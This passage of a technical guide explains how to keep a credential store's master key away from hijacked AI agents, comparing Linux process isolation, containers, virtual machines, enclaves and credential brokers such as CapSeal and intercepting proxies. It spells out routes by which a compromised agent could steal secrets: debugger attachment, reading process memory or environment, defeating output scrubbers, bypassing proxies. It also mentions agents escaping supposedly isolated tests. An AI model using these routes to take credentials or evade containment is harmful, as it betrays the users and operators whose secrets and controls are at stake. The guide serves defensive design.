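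An operator can switch off risky nodes, and GitGuardian suggests starting with those that run commands, open SSH connections or handle repositories. Since October 2026, administrators of n8n's Enterprise edition have been able to control which nodes each project may use. According to n8n's *Changelog*, these rules also apply to agents' tools. These measures close individual routes to the key, but the main process still has hundreds of jobs besides decryption, and a file-reading bug in any of them can expose it.

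n8n moved only the Code node out of its large main process and left the key there, whereas OpenSSH's programmers had put the private key in a small process. n8n's approach was probably much less work, and it dealt with the most obvious danger. But if n8n had put the key in a small process with its own user account, the file reads through the Git node would not have revealed it. An attacker in the main process might still have been able to request decryptions.

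Separation also doesn't protect an operator who chose a guessable key. GitGuardian found 129 instances on the internet whose public identifiers matched weak keys that people had exposed on GitHub. An attacker could decrypt a stolen database from any of those instances without running code on the server.

### The default in late 2026

n8n still uses internal mode unless the operator changes the setting. Task runners have been on by default since 2.0, so an unmodified installation no longer runs Code node scripts in the main process, but it runs them under an identity that can open the key file. n8n has deprecated internal mode from version 3.0 and logs a warning at start-up when it is in use. It plans to remove the mode in a future version, without giving a date. In November 2026 the stable release was 2.49.8, while n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* described 3.0 as an early access release.

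Operators who choose external mode should confirm that it is working by checking n8n's logs, which list the runners that have registered. In a forum post, *[Bug?] Internal "JS Task Runner" spawns despite N8N_RUNNERS_MODE=external in v2.0.3*, one user reported that an internal runner had started anyway and taken all the tasks, while the external runner sat idle. The cause is unclear, and the problem may have been specific to that installation.

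n8n has been stricter with code that its own AI assistant runs. The assistant, which builds and tests workflows from a user's description, executes code in an isolated sandbox and "never on your n8n server". The finished workflows are ordinary ones, however. If the assistant puts a Code node in one of them, that code presumably goes to whichever runner the operator has configured, and by default that is still the internal one.

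## Choose how strong the boundary must be

n8n gives operators two places to run a user's code: a second process under the same user, or a separate container. A designer starting from scratch has more choices, ranging from a barrier inside one process to a separate computer. They differ in what enforces the separation and in what the agent and the key still share.

### Seven boundaries from weakest to strongest

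The table assumes that an attacker already controls the agent process and wants to copy the master key from the broker.

| Boundary | What enforces it | What an attacker must break | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation inside one process | A WebAssembly runtime, or the processor's memory-protection keys | The runtime, or a function it offers to confined code; with protection keys, sometimes nothing | The process itself, user identity, files, kernel, hardware |
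| Second process, same user | The kernel, through separate address spaces | Often nothing, because one user's programs may inspect each other | User identity, files, kernel, hardware |
| Process under another user | The kernel, through checks on user identity | The kernel, a program that runs as root, or a careless file permission | Kernel, hardware, files open to both users |
| Separate container | The kernel, through separate views of files, processes and network | The kernel or the container software | Kernel, hardware, any folder or network connected to both |
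| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines | The hypervisor | Hardware, the host's administrators |
| Separate host | Separate hardware and network rules | The broker's network service, or an administrator's account | Network, administrators, update systems |
| Enclave | The processor | The processor's protection, or the enclave's own code | Hardware, if the agent runs on the same machine |

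Two of these positions are debatable. WebAssembly can protect a key better than a second process under the same user if all the untrusted code runs inside WebAssembly. Enclaves come last because only they are designed to protect the key from someone with root on the machine that uses it. But an enclave on the agent's own machine shares a processor with the agent, unlike a separate host.

### Isolation inside one process

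A WebAssembly runtime gives each program a block of memory and prevents it from reading anything outside that block. The program can open files or network connections only by calling functions that the host program provides. IronClaw, a security-focused agent that Pirch and colleagues examined, runs tools this way and limits them to one workspace folder and a list of approved web addresses. These limits apply only to tools that IronClaw calls directly, not to tools behind a Model Context Protocol server.

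To escape a WebAssembly sandbox, an attacker needs either a bug in the runtime or a host function that does too much. n8n's Python sandbox used WebAssembly, and researchers escaped it through functions that sandboxed code could still call. WebAssembly also doesn't protect the key from a malicious library that the agent's own program loads, because the library runs outside the confined memory, in the same process as the key.

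Memory-protection keys are a processor feature unrelated to encryption. A program labels pages of its memory with small numbers, and a register in the processor records which labels the running code may access. Changing the register takes one instruction and doesn't involve the kernel, so it is very fast. But any code in the process can execute that instruction, so a designer would have to inspect all code for it before the code runs. This is difficult when an agent keeps writing new code.

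A process can also get around the labels by asking the Linux kernel to read the process's own memory through a file. The kernel always allows this, according to the Linux man-pages, and it doesn't apply the labels to such a read.

### Why a second process under the same user may protect little

Keeping the master key in a separate broker process keeps it out of the agent's memory, crash dumps and logs. This helps against accidents and bugs like Heartbleed that leak leftover memory. It helps much less against a hijacked agent that runs as the same user as the broker.

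Debugger access is the most direct route. When one process tries to inspect another, Linux works through a series of checks, which the Linux man-pages set out. In outline, the kernel:

1. allows the access if the caller and the target are the same process;
2. refuses it unless the caller's user and group IDs match the target's, or the caller has `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`, a privilege to debug other processes;
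3. refuses it if the target is "non-dumpable", a setting that a program can apply to itself, unless the caller has that privilege;
4. asks its security modules, one of which refuses a caller that lacks any of the target's privileges, unless the caller has `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`;
5. allows the access if nothing has refused it.

Unless the operator or the broker's programmer has taken precautions, an agent and a broker that run as ordinary programs under the same user pass all of these checks. The agent can then attach to the broker and read the key.

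It can also read the key without a debugger by opening the file where Linux exposes the broker's memory. Another file lists the broker's initial environment variables. The kernel treats reading that list as less dangerous than attaching, so some protections that block attaching don't block reading the list.

An agent can often get the master key even more easily through shared configuration. The broker must load the key at start-up, and an agent running as the same user can open any file the broker can. If a passphrase protects the file, the agent may still be able to alter the broker's program or settings and capture the passphrase when the user types it.

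svault-ai, a secret store built for AI agents, gives direct evidence about a master key. It wraps each vault's data key under a master key, and wraps the master key under the user's passphrase. An optional background process checks each agent's request before releasing a secret. According to svault-ai's *Security model*, which describes version 0.9.4, those checks are meant for "cooperative and semi-trusted agents". The developers acknowledge that a hostile process under the same user can read the background process's memory directly.

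svault-ai's *Architecture*, which describes version 1.0.0, lists a file that caches the master key for up to six hours while the store is unlocked. Only the file's owner may read it, but an agent that runs as the owner passes that test. The cache must hold the key in a usable form, since its purpose is to save the user from retyping the passphrase. An agent that copied it could open every vault without making a single request for svault-ai to refuse.

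An attacker may not need the key while the vault is unlocked. tsafe, a command-line secret store, has a background process that keeps a vault unlocked for eight hours by default, so later commands skip the password prompt. A hijacked agent in the same shell session can run the ordinary fetch command for every secret in the vault.

The background process compares the process ID in each request with the one the kernel reports. This stops a program from claiming another's process ID, but a hijacked agent can pass this check by giving its own ID. Unlocking also puts a session token in the user's shell, and programs started from that shell probably inherit it.

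### What Linux can add, and what each measure leaves open

Yama, the optional Linux module that restricts debugging, has four settings. Setting 0 adds no restrictions. Setting 1, the default where Yama is installed, lets a process attach only to processes it started, directly or indirectly. Setting 2 requires `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` to attach. Setting 3 forbids attachment and can't be undone while the system is running.

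Under setting 1, an agent that launches the broker can attach to it, because the broker is its descendant. The agent can't attach if the broker launches it or the system starts them separately. However, a program can choose to let a process that isn't its ancestor attach. According to the Linux kernel documentation, browsers do this for their crash handlers, and a program can even open itself to any process that would otherwise have permission.

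Yama leaves two gaps. First, it restricts attaching to a process but not the weaker kind of access needed to read environment variables, so an agent running as the same user as the broker can still read the broker's environment variables under every setting. Second, user namespaces, which let ordinary Linux users create containers, give the user who creates one full debugging rights over the processes in it, which defeats settings 1 and 2. If a broker confines itself in a user namespace, an agent running as the same user outside can therefore attack it more easily.

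Making the broker non-dumpable closes the environment-variable gap, because the kernel checks this setting for both kinds of access. Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)* (2026) says that a non-dumpable process also produces no core dumps and that ordinary processes can't attach to it. Linux applies the setting by default when a process changes its user identity or starts from a program file that grants it extra privileges. Other programs have to request it. `ssh-agent`, which holds login keys, does, but the kernel documentation notes that many programs don't.

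A program that has to request the setting is briefly exposed after it starts. A same-user agent may also be able to start its own copy of the broker under a debugger and let that copy load the key. Root and the creator of a user namespace that the broker runs in can both ignore the setting.

Locking a key's memory keeps it out of swap, the disk space that Linux uses when memory runs short, but doesn't restrict who can read it. According to the Linux manual page *mlock(2)*, suspending a laptop or some desktop computers copies all of memory to disk, even if it is locked. Locks also cover whole pages, and one unlock cancels every earlier lock on a page, so if two keys share a page and the program unlocks the first, it also unlocks the second.

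Secret memory goes further because the kernel removes the key's memory from its own page tables. The kernel then can't fetch the key for another process, so an attempt to read it through the memory file fails. The program receives a file descriptor, a numbered handle for that memory, and only processes with the handle can map it. According to Linux man-pages' *memfd_secret(2)*, Linux has had secret memory since version 5.14 and has enabled it by default since 6.5.

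According to the manual, secret memory isn't guaranteed to protect a key completely. A child process inherits the handle unless the broker closes it. Encryption libraries usually make unprotected working copies of a key in ordinary memory. And a debugger that has already attached can make the broker copy the key out, so a broker that uses secret memory should also be non-dumpable.

The last measure is for the broker to check who is making requests. If the agent and the broker communicate through a local socket (a connection between programs on one machine), the broker can get the caller's user and group IDs from the kernel. According to Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)* manual page, these IDs are reliable because a caller can change them only by connecting under a different identity.

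Checking a caller's user ID is useful only if the agent runs under a different ID from the user. svault-ai's background process rejects callers with another user ID and records the ID of each caller it accepts. An agent can't forge the recorded ID, but if it runs as the user, its entries have the same ID as the user's own.

*Local Security Model* describes the same weakness in a background process that handles messages for agents. Only the owner could connect to its socket, but the process accepted any name a caller gave. Any script the user ran could give the coordinating agent's name and delete that agent's message history. Version 0.9.0 added a check on the caller's process ID, which can distinguish one program from another but can't detect that an approved program has been hijacked.

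The IDs are also recorded at the time of connection, so if a privileged program opens the connection and then hands it to the agent, the broker still gets the privileged program's IDs. Similarly, a client that checks the server's identity gets the identity the server had when it began listening, even if the server has changed identity since, as Tikhonov (2023) pointed out in a proposed correction to the Linux manual.

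Even with all these measures, a broker that runs as the same user as the agent still shares its files with the agent and answers the agent's requests. Running the broker as a separate user blocks both debugging and file access, and makes the caller check meaningful. The other measures work best when added to this separation.

### Another user or another container

If the agent runs as a different user from the broker, it fails the kernel's second check, provided that it has no root rights and cannot become the broker's user. File permissions need checking separately. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, keeps credentials in unencrypted files and that other users may be able to read its data folder. A broker that stored its key in an unencrypted file that other users could read would expose it to every account on the machine.

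On a developer's laptop, it is probably easier to move the broker to its own account than to move the agent. The agent can then keep the developer's identity, which it needs to edit the developer's files. This fails if the developer's account can become root without a password, because the agent can too.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but shares the machine's kernel with every other container. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that runs the agent in one container and its tool servers in others. The platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually a tool server. The containers have separate files and processes but share a loopback interface, a network connection that stays within the machine. Unlike a local socket, a loopback connection doesn't show a broker which user is calling, so the broker would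 need another way to identify the agent. The paper reports no attack tests.

Pirch and colleagues attacked four agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They installed each in its own virtual machine, restored a clean copy before every test, and recorded the agent's actions at the kernel level. An attack counted as successful if it worked within three tries. Two of the attacks targeted secrets, one in environment variables and the other in credential stores. Both succeeded against OpenClaw, which runs without a sandbox by default, and failed against the other three.

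NemoClaw runs a whole OpenClaw agent inside a container, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the container and its restrictions add. Nanobot's good result depended on the researchers switching on a sandbox that is off by default. Small mistakes still let attackers change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt. The tests used simple, direct attacks on credentials, so they are good evidence that a sandbox blocks easy theft, but little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker with a kernel exploit.

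Operators can also undo a container's protection by accident. An agent that runs as root in the broker's container can usually switch to the broker's user identity. Giving the agent access to the software that manages the containers is worse, because the agent could start a new container with the host's files mounted inside it. Coding agents sometimes have this access so that they can build and test container images.

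### Virtual machines, separate hosts and enclaves

Coding agents often need root to install software. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent can have root inside it without gaining any rights over a broker outside. To reach the broker's memory, an attacker has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in its virtual disks and network cards. Shared folders, or a backup that both sides can open, would bypass the hypervisor.

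Container platforms can make this boundary look stronger than it is. Some run each group of containers in its own virtual machine. If the agent and the broker are in the same group, they share that machine's kernel, and the hypervisor protects the rest of the host from them but does not protect the broker from the agent.

A separate host leaves the network as the main route between agent and broker. The attacker then has to break the broker's network service or take over an account that administers both machines. A shared update system is also a risk because it can install malicious code on both. Network isolation also needs testing. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how agents reached outside systems in 2026 from tests that were supposed to be isolated.

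An enclave protects the key from the broker's own machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks reads from outside it, even by the operating system. It can also sign a statement of which code the enclave is running, so that another system can release the master key only to that code. The operating system still decides when the enclave runs and what data it receives. A bug in the enclave's code can still leak the key, so that code should be small.

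### Has a vault on the agent's host only moved the secret?

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues that a vault on the agent's own host "hasn't protected the secret, only moved it." He said this in a Help Net Security interview, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, while listing ways credential proxies go wrong, but he offered no test of the claim.

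The claim holds well for a vault that runs under the agent's user identity because of the kernel's rules, and svault-ai's developers acknowledge this about their own product. It also holds for memory-protection keys when the agent can run arbitrary machine code. For WebAssembly, it depends on whether any untrusted code runs outside the runtime.

If the vault runs under another user or in another container, an agent without root can't copy the master key unless it finds a flaw or a misconfiguration. An agent that becomes root on the host can read the vault in either case.

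A separate virtual machine on the same physical computer is a clearer exception, because an agent with root in its own virtual machine still can't read the memory of the one that holds the key. An enclave on the agent's host is an even clearer exception, because it is designed to keep the key from the host's root user.

Thakker may have meant something narrower. The sample policy in the same interview requires credentials to go through "a broker the agent can't read", but doesn't require the broker to run on another computer. He also points out that a hijacked agent can misuse whatever access it legitimately has, which is true wherever the vault runs. His claim would be a more accurate design rule if it referred to a vault running under the agent's own user identity.

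### Why shared processors limit every boundary

All the boundaries up to the virtual machine assume that the processor keeps one program's data away from another. Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in 2018, showed that this assumption can fail even when the software has no bugs. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. In a typical Spectre attack:

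1. the attacker repeats a harmless request until the processor expects a certain safety check to pass;
2. the attacker sends a request that should fail the check;
3. the processor runs ahead and reads a secret byte before the check has finished;
4. it uses that byte to choose which piece of memory to load into its cache, a small, fast store;
5. it notices the wrong guess and discards the result, but the loaded piece stays in the cache;
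6. the attacker times several memory reads, finds the fast one, and works out the byte.

Thirty-two successful rounds would reveal a 32-byte master key, though real attacks need many more because the timings are noisy. A broker is a convenient target because the attacker can have the agent send requests that make the broker use the key repeatedly.

Attacks like Spectre weaken isolation inside one process most, because the attacker's code and the key share an address space. Browser makers responded by moving different websites into separate processes. Kernels and hypervisors now clear some of the processor's internal state when they switch between programs, which blocks many known attacks and makes the system slower. But researchers have kept finding new ones. Zenbleed, published in 2023, let code on some AMD processors read data from other processes and virtual machines on the same core.

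Enclaves can also be breached through processor flaws. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted secrets from enclaves on Intel processors, including the keys used to certify which code an enclave was running. Intel issued fixes, but an enclave on the agent's machine still depends on the processor having no similar flaw.

Keeping the agent and the broker on different processor cores removes some of these channels. Running the broker on a separate host with no untrusted code removes nearly all of them, though an attacker may still learn something by timing replies over the network. These attacks take far more skill than opening a readable file, so for most designers they matter only after simpler attacks are blocked.

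### Choosing from two inputs

The strength of the boundary depends mainly on whether the agent runs arbitrary code and how much the master key unlocks. The cut-offs below are judgement calls.

1. Decide whether the agent runs arbitrary code. The answer is yes if it has a shell or a code interpreter, can install packages, or can write files that another program later executes. If nobody is sure, assume yes.
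2. Count what the master key opens, including old backups. The count should cover the whole store, even if the agent normally uses only a few records.
3. Find the minimum boundary in the table.

| What the master key unlocks | Agent runs no arbitrary code | Agent runs arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| One person's credentials | Process under another user | Separate container, with the broker under another user |
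| One organisation's credentials | Separate container, with the broker under another user | Virtual machine |
| Many customers' credentials | Virtual machine | Separate host, plus an enclave if its administrators are not trusted |

4. If the agent needs root, use at least a virtual machine.
5. List what the two sides still share, such as folders, backups, administrators' accounts and update systems, and remove whatever they don't need.

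The table omits a second process under the same user because any agent, even one that never runs its own code, may load a malicious library. A second process is still a reasonable first step for an existing product, since it keeps the key out of the agent's logs and crash dumps and makes a later move to another user easier.

In the running example, the master key protects 100,000 customer credentials and the agent runs code, so the key would need to be on a separate host. A company that can't provide one could split the credentials among, for example, 100 master keys, so that each unlocks only 1,000. The split helps only if different brokers hold the keys behind separate boundaries, because an attacker who broke into a single broker holding all 100 could still unlock every credential.

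## Decide what the key-holding process will do for the agent

The designer has to decide which requests the broker will accept and what it will send back. If the broker runs on its own host but answers each request with a decrypted credential, the master key is out of the agent's reach, but every credential the agent asks for still ends up in the agent process. The published designs deal with API keys, passwords and SSH keys. They are relevant to the master key because the process that answers these requests can usually also use that key.

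### Four interfaces

| What the broker does | What reaches the agent process | What a hijacked agent can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the credential | The credential | The credential, which works anywhere until it expires or its owner revokes it |
| Starts one command with the credential in its environment | The command's output, and often the credential | The credential, if the agent chooses the command or runs as the same user |
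| Adds the credential to an outgoing request | The service's response | The data in the response, and the credential only if the response repeats it |
| Performs a defined operation | The result | Whatever the result contains |

Returning the credential to the agent is the simplest interface and works with every service. In an example from TechStackups, Claude Code fetched a password from a Bitwarden vault and filled in a login form by itself. The vault had kept the password encrypted, but the agent handled it in plaintext. A token that expires after a minute leaves less time for misuse, though a hijacked agent may need only a few seconds.

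Putting the credential in a child process's environment keeps it out of the transcript, but the protection depends on who chooses the command. A hijacked agent can choose one that prints the environment, such as `printenv`, which Bitwarden warns developers about. Even if the command is harmless, an agent running as the same user can often read that environment. The interface is much safer when the broker sets the command in advance and runs it as another user, but it is then nearly a defined operation.

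When the broker adds the credential to an outgoing request, the agent writes the request but never handles the credential. The broker has to control where the request goes, since a token sent to an attacker's server is stolen. It also has to control where in the request the token goes. Some brokers give the agent a placeholder and replace it with the real token as the request goes out. If a broker replaced the placeholder anywhere in the request, a hijacked agent could put it in a public comment and then read the token on the web page.

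A defined operation gives the agent the least access. For example, the agent asks the broker to create an issue with a certain title and text, and gets back the issue's number. The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain each operation.

For most agents, adding the credential to outgoing requests is probably the best default, because one mechanism covers hundreds of services. Defined operations are worth the effort for the most dangerous credentials, such as SSH keys to production servers.

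### Why none of them should return the master key

The agent has no use for the master key, and a leaked copy would open the whole store.

A broker can also let an agent use the master key without limit, even if it never releases the key itself. If the broker unwraps any data key it receives, a hijacked agent with a copy of the database could submit all 100,000 wrapped keys and get them back unwrapped. The agent should instead name a connection, such as "GitHub", and let the broker find the record and check that it belongs to the user whose task is running.

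Key replacement, backups and diagnostics need a separate interface that the agent cannot reach. The broker should also return short, fixed error codes, because a full debugging trace might include a key that was in memory.

### Why scrubbing output is weaker than withholding the secret

Some tools give a command the secret, then scrub the command's output by replacing the secret with asterisks before the agent sees it. A scrubber can recognise only the forms its programmers thought of. A hijacked agent can have the command print the secret backwards or with a space after every character. Jin and colleagues similarly point out that models can transform or paraphrase a credential they have read.

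The command can leak the secret without printing it, by sending it over the network or writing it to a file that the agent opens later. A command can also reveal one bit of the secret by succeeding or failing according to that bit's value. A 32-byte key has 256 bits, so 256 such commands would reveal the whole key, and a scrubber would find nothing to remove.

None of these tricks works if the command never had the secret. GitHub's *Copilot SDK Driver Specification* takes this approach for programs that drive its Copilot agent. The software that launches such a program must not put GitHub login tokens in the program's environment. Instead, it supplies a connection token created for that run, which the program shares with a separate Copilot process.

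Scrubbing still helps against accidental leaks, such as a service repeating a login header in an error message. The scrubber needs a copy of the secret to search for it, so the scrubber belongs in the broker.

### One call through CapSeal

CapSeal, a design by Jin and colleagues, adds credentials to web requests and runs SSH commands as defined operations. The agent holds a handle for a "capability", which is permission to perform one narrow kind of action, and never holds a credential.

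Suppose one of the agent's 200 calls creates an issue in a software project on GitHub. The call would pass through six stages:

1. Registration: the agent's tools connect to the broker through a local socket. The broker asks the kernel who is calling and opens a session tied to that connection.
2. Capability request: the agent names the secret it wants to use and the scope it needs, which here is the POST method, GitHub's API host, the path for that project's issues and the expected structure of the body.
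3. Policy check: a policy engine grants the request, refuses it or demands extra approval. If it grants the request, the agent receives a handle.
4. Invocation: the agent sends the handle, the issue's title and text, and some data that guards against replay.
5. Execution: the broker checks the invocation, adds the token, sends the request to GitHub and returns the response with any credentials removed.
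6. Audit record: the broker adds the event to a log that links its records cryptographically, so that a later change to one of them is detectable.

In the running example, only the execution stage would need the master key, so the broker can refuse a bad request at any earlier stage without decrypting anything.

#### The caller check

As with svault-ai, using the kernel to identify the caller helps only if the agent has its own user identity. CapSeal also has an adapter that presents the broker to the agent as a set of ordinary tools. If the adapter runs as a separate program, the kernel presumably reports the adapter's identity instead of the agent's, so any program that can reach the adapter can act as the agent.

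#### Replay protection

To prevent replay attacks, in which someone records a valid message and sends it again, each CapSeal invocation carries a sequence number that must keep rising, a random value that the broker accepts only once, and a timestamp in milliseconds. The broker also requires an active session, an unexpired handle and remaining call quota. A stolen handle is useless outside the session and connection for which the broker issued it.

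These checks stop an outsider from repeating the agent's request to create an issue, but a hijacked agent can still make new requests with fresh numbers and timestamps, up to the quota.

#### Limits on host, path and body

Fixing the host keeps the token away from other servers, and fixing the method and path prevents the agent from using it to delete the project or change who may access it. CapSeal also limits the size of the request body, accepts only approved headers and rejects any login header that the agent supplies.

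The broker then checks the body against a schema, which lists the allowed fields and their types. For the GitHub call, a schema could allow only a title and some text. This check can't detect whether the text contains a customer's private data.

The agent proposes its own scope. If the policy engine approves every proposal, a hijacked agent will request every path on the host, so an operator has to write policies that define which scopes are acceptable.

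Jin and colleagues describe the order of the last steps inconsistently. In one passage the broker adds the credential and then checks the body, while in another it refuses a malformed body before using any credential. A designer should choose the second order, because it avoids decrypting a token for a request that is going to fail.

### Why CapSeal runs SSH commands itself

To log in with SSH, a client proves that it has a private key by signing data tied to that connection. A broker could do this signing, as `ssh-agent` does, so that the agent could log in without holding the key.

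The client sends its commands after it has logged in, so the signature request a signing service receives does not include what the agent will do with the connection. Jin and colleagues argue that a reusable signing service would leave the agent with a powerful channel whose misuse is hard to limit.

CapSeal's broker opens the connection and runs the command itself. It checks the remote host and user, compares the command with an approved template, and limits the number of arguments. One capability in the experiments allowed three arguments and 2,048 bytes of output. The broker also checks the server's host key against a recorded one, so it won't run the command if an attacker has redirected the connection to another machine.

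The drawback is compatibility, since developers who normally let a remote machine use their `ssh-agent` have to change how they work. A template is also only as strict as the command it allows, so one that allows a script interpreter allows almost anything.

A service that unwraps data keys on request has the same weakness as a signing service, since it can't monitor what the caller does with the result.

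### Credential sidecars

A credential sidecar is a small container that runs next to the agent's container and adds credentials to the agent's requests. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes one for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit there in March 2026 found 12 exported credentials, including a GitHub token, in one agent's shell start-up file. Two agents had configuration files that any user on the machine could read.

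With the sidecar, the agent sends language model requests to a local port without including an API key. The sidecar adds the key, forwards each request to the model's provider and returns the answer. It also restricts the destination, size and rate of requests.

Maiti claims that the sidecar eliminates the kind of exposure the audit found. Maiti reports 90 days of improvements to the company's agents but lists the sidecar as a target for a later migration. During those 90 days, the agents ran on virtual machines that still kept credentials in files, so the results don't show how well a sidecar works. The audit is still good evidence that credentials get stored carelessly.

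Maiti plans to run the agents under gVisor, software that intercepts a container's requests to the host's kernel. As with a shared virtual machine, running the sidecar in the agent's gVisor sandbox would do little to protect the sidecar from the agent.

### Proxies that intercept encrypted traffic

A sidecar like Maiti's needs the agent's software to send its requests to a special address. An intercepting proxy works with programs that know nothing about it, such as `git` or `curl`. TLS, the encryption used on the web, normally prevents anything between a program and a service from reading or changing a request, so the proxy has to take the service's place. Infisical's *Agent Vault* explains how the company's proxy does this:

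1. The operator sets `HTTPS_PROXY`, an environment variable that tells most programs to send web traffic through a proxy.
2. A program asks the proxy for a connection to a service and supplies a session token.
3. The proxy presents its own certificate for that service. The operator has already configured the agent's machine to accept it.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, removes any credential the agent attached and adds the real one.
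5. It opens a second encrypted connection to the real service, checks that service's certificate and forwards the request.

Infisical released Agent Vault as a research preview in April 2026 and announced a commercial successor, Agent Proxy, in July. By late November, however, its documentation listed Agent Proxy as deprecated and directed new users to Agent Vault.

According to Infisical, an operator of the current product groups services into an "access bundle" and can restrict each service to certain methods and paths. A session gives the agent one bundle until the session expires or someone revokes it, and revocation takes effect within about a minute by default. Infisical doesn't mention checking the structure of the request body, so CapSeal's limits appear to be tighter.

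An agent can remove the `HTTPS_PROXY` setting and try to connect directly. Infisical therefore tells operators to block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. An agent that bypasses the proxy gains no credential, but it can send data out unrecorded and use any credential it has found elsewhere.

Blocking direct connections doesn't help much if the proxy will forward requests anywhere. By default, Agent Proxy forwarded requests to hosts that the operator hadn't listed, though it added no credentials to those requests. Operators of Agent Vault can make the proxy refuse requests to any host outside the bundle.

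#### What the proxy can read

Infisical gave the agent and Agent Proxy separate identities. The agent could use its identity to send traffic through the proxy but not to read secrets. The proxy used its own identity to fetch the secrets from Infisical's server and kept them in memory while the agent was active.

A proxy built this way receives decrypted credentials, so the master key can stay with the store. But the built-in role for Infisical's Agent Proxy could read every secret in a project. An attacker who took over a proxy with that role could request all of them from the server without the master key. Infisical recommended running the proxy on a separate machine and creating a custom role if operators wanted a narrower scope.

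### Password managers

A password manager normally fills in logins for a person. Bitwarden and 1Password have both built ways for agents to use their vaults, but the two products differ in what they pass to the agent.

#### Bitwarden Agent Access

Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* introduces a toolkit that lets an agent request one credential at a time. Once the user approves the request, the credential travels through an encrypted tunnel. According to a walkthrough on DEV Community, the requester can't list the rest of the vault, which limits what a hijacked agent can discover.

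The toolkit's `run` command then puts the credential into a child process's environment. That process holds the password in plaintext, although Bitwarden says its approach helps prevent the exposure of plaintext passwords. Approval helps only if the user knows what the command will do with the password. Bitwarden called the release a "very early alpha" and advised people to test it with sample data.

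Bitwarden also works with OneCLI, an open-source gateway that adds API keys to outgoing requests. According to OneCLI, Bitwarden handles the vault and the approval, while the gateway handles the requests. With the gateway, the key does not have to enter the agent's environment. API calls are therefore considerably safer through OneCLI than through `run`, even with the same vault, so a reviewer should ask which one a company uses.

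#### 1Password

*Securing the agentic future* (Srinivas, 2025) sets out 1Password's position that it would not expose raw credentials through the Model Context Protocol. Software should add credentials on the agent's behalf where possible. If it has to give the agent a credential, that credential should be short-lived, revocable and narrow in scope.

Malnick (2026), in *How 1Password secures agent architectures*, draws the trust boundary between the model and its "chassis", the ordinary program that calls the model and carries out its actions. The chassis adds the secrets, and the model's context counts as untrusted. This keeps secrets out of prompts, but the chassis also includes the agent's control loop, and any code in that process can read the secrets. A designer who follows Malnick's advice should put the part of the chassis that handles secrets in a separate process.

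1Password for Claude, which signs Anthropic's Claude in to websites, comes closer to that. According to 1Password, Claude asks to sign in to a site, and the user approves the request in the 1Password app. 1Password's browser extension then fills in the password and submits the form. Claude stops reading the page until this is finished, and if the login fails, the extension clears the password before Claude resumes reading. Claude receives the item's title, username and website, and is told whether the login worked.

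The agent doesn't receive the password, but it does get a signed-in browser session, and 1Password relies on Anthropic's safeguards to govern what the agent does there. 1Password also accepts the risk that code running as the same user could interfere with its protections. An agent with a shell under the user's account can run such code, so the design suits an agent that only uses a browser better than one that also runs commands.

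### Separating the decision from the delivery

CapSeal's broker grants capabilities and carries out the actions they allow, although it can consult an outside policy engine. CB4A, Hartman's draft specification, requires two components, neither of which may do the other's job. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the credential delivery point handles the credentials.

An agent sends the decision point a signed form that names the service, the action and how long it needs access. The form has a space for a justification, but the decision point must ignore it, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one. 1Password likewise treats everything in Claude's request as an unverified claim. If the decision point approves the request, it sends a signed decision to the delivery point, which fetches the stored credential from a vault and uses it to obtain a short-lived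 token for the agent.

#### Tokens or a proxy

Hartman prefers this use of short-lived tokens because the agent can then call services directly. A proxy that inserts the credential adds a network hop to every call, can become a bottleneck, and stops all the agents if it fails. The draft keeps the proxy for services that can't issue or protect such tokens. It also allows the broker to hand over a long-lived credential and revoke it later, but discourages this.

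A short-lived token is still vulnerable because the agent holds it. Hartman makes a stolen token useless on its own by tying it to a private key that the agent must use to sign each request. A thief who takes both can still use the token, and so can an attacker who hijacks the agent, because the agent has both.

Posta, whose company sells a proxy of this kind, argues that the proxy should come first. Tying tokens to keys works only if the issuer and the service both support it, and most services don't. His argument is convincing for agents that run arbitrary code, since an attacker can read whatever those agents hold. Tokens, which also keep the master key away from the agent, make more sense when an agent makes a great many calls to a service that can restrict each token tightly.

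#### The draft's status

CB4A is one person's proposal, not an Internet standard. Its first version was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In late August, the draft's page on the standards body's website still listed only that version, and no successor seems to have appeared. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a separate protocol rather than a new version of CB4A.

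#### What the separation protects

An attacker who takes over the decision point gets no stored credentials, but can approve anything. If they have also hijacked an agent to collect the tokens, false approvals would give them access to any service the delivery point covers.

An attacker who takes over the delivery point gains its access to the vault. The attacker can also skip the check for signed approvals, because that check runs inside the delivery point. Hartman cites the check as the reason the separation protects against this attack too, but the separation would limit this attacker only if the vault, or whatever holds the master key, also required proof of approval before each decryption.

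## Keep the master key out of the broker as well

Once the agent can't reach the master key, the broker becomes the obvious target. It accepts requests from agents, loads other people's libraries and connects to many outside services, so it will probably have an exploitable flaw at some point. Hartman's warning in *CB4A* against keeping many long-lived credentials in one process applies to the broker too.

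Posta compares three designs for agentgateway by how much of the store an attacker can read after taking over the process that decrypts it. His article, published in August 2026 and revised in October, is about the master key itself, unlike most published work on agents' secrets. He argues from the designs and reports no attack tests.

Agentgateway divides the broker's work between a controller, which stores and decrypts credentials, and a gateway, which adds them to outgoing requests. Posta uses "broker" differently, to mean the grant issuer.

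| Posta's term | What it does | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| KEK | Encrypts the data keys | Master key |
| DEK | Encrypts one credential | Data key |
| Controller, or STS | Stores and decrypts credentials | Broker (the half that decrypts) |
| Gateway | Sends requests with the credential added | Broker (the half that acts) |
| Broker | Authorises a single decryption | Grant issuer |
| AWS KMS | Uses the master key on request | Key service |

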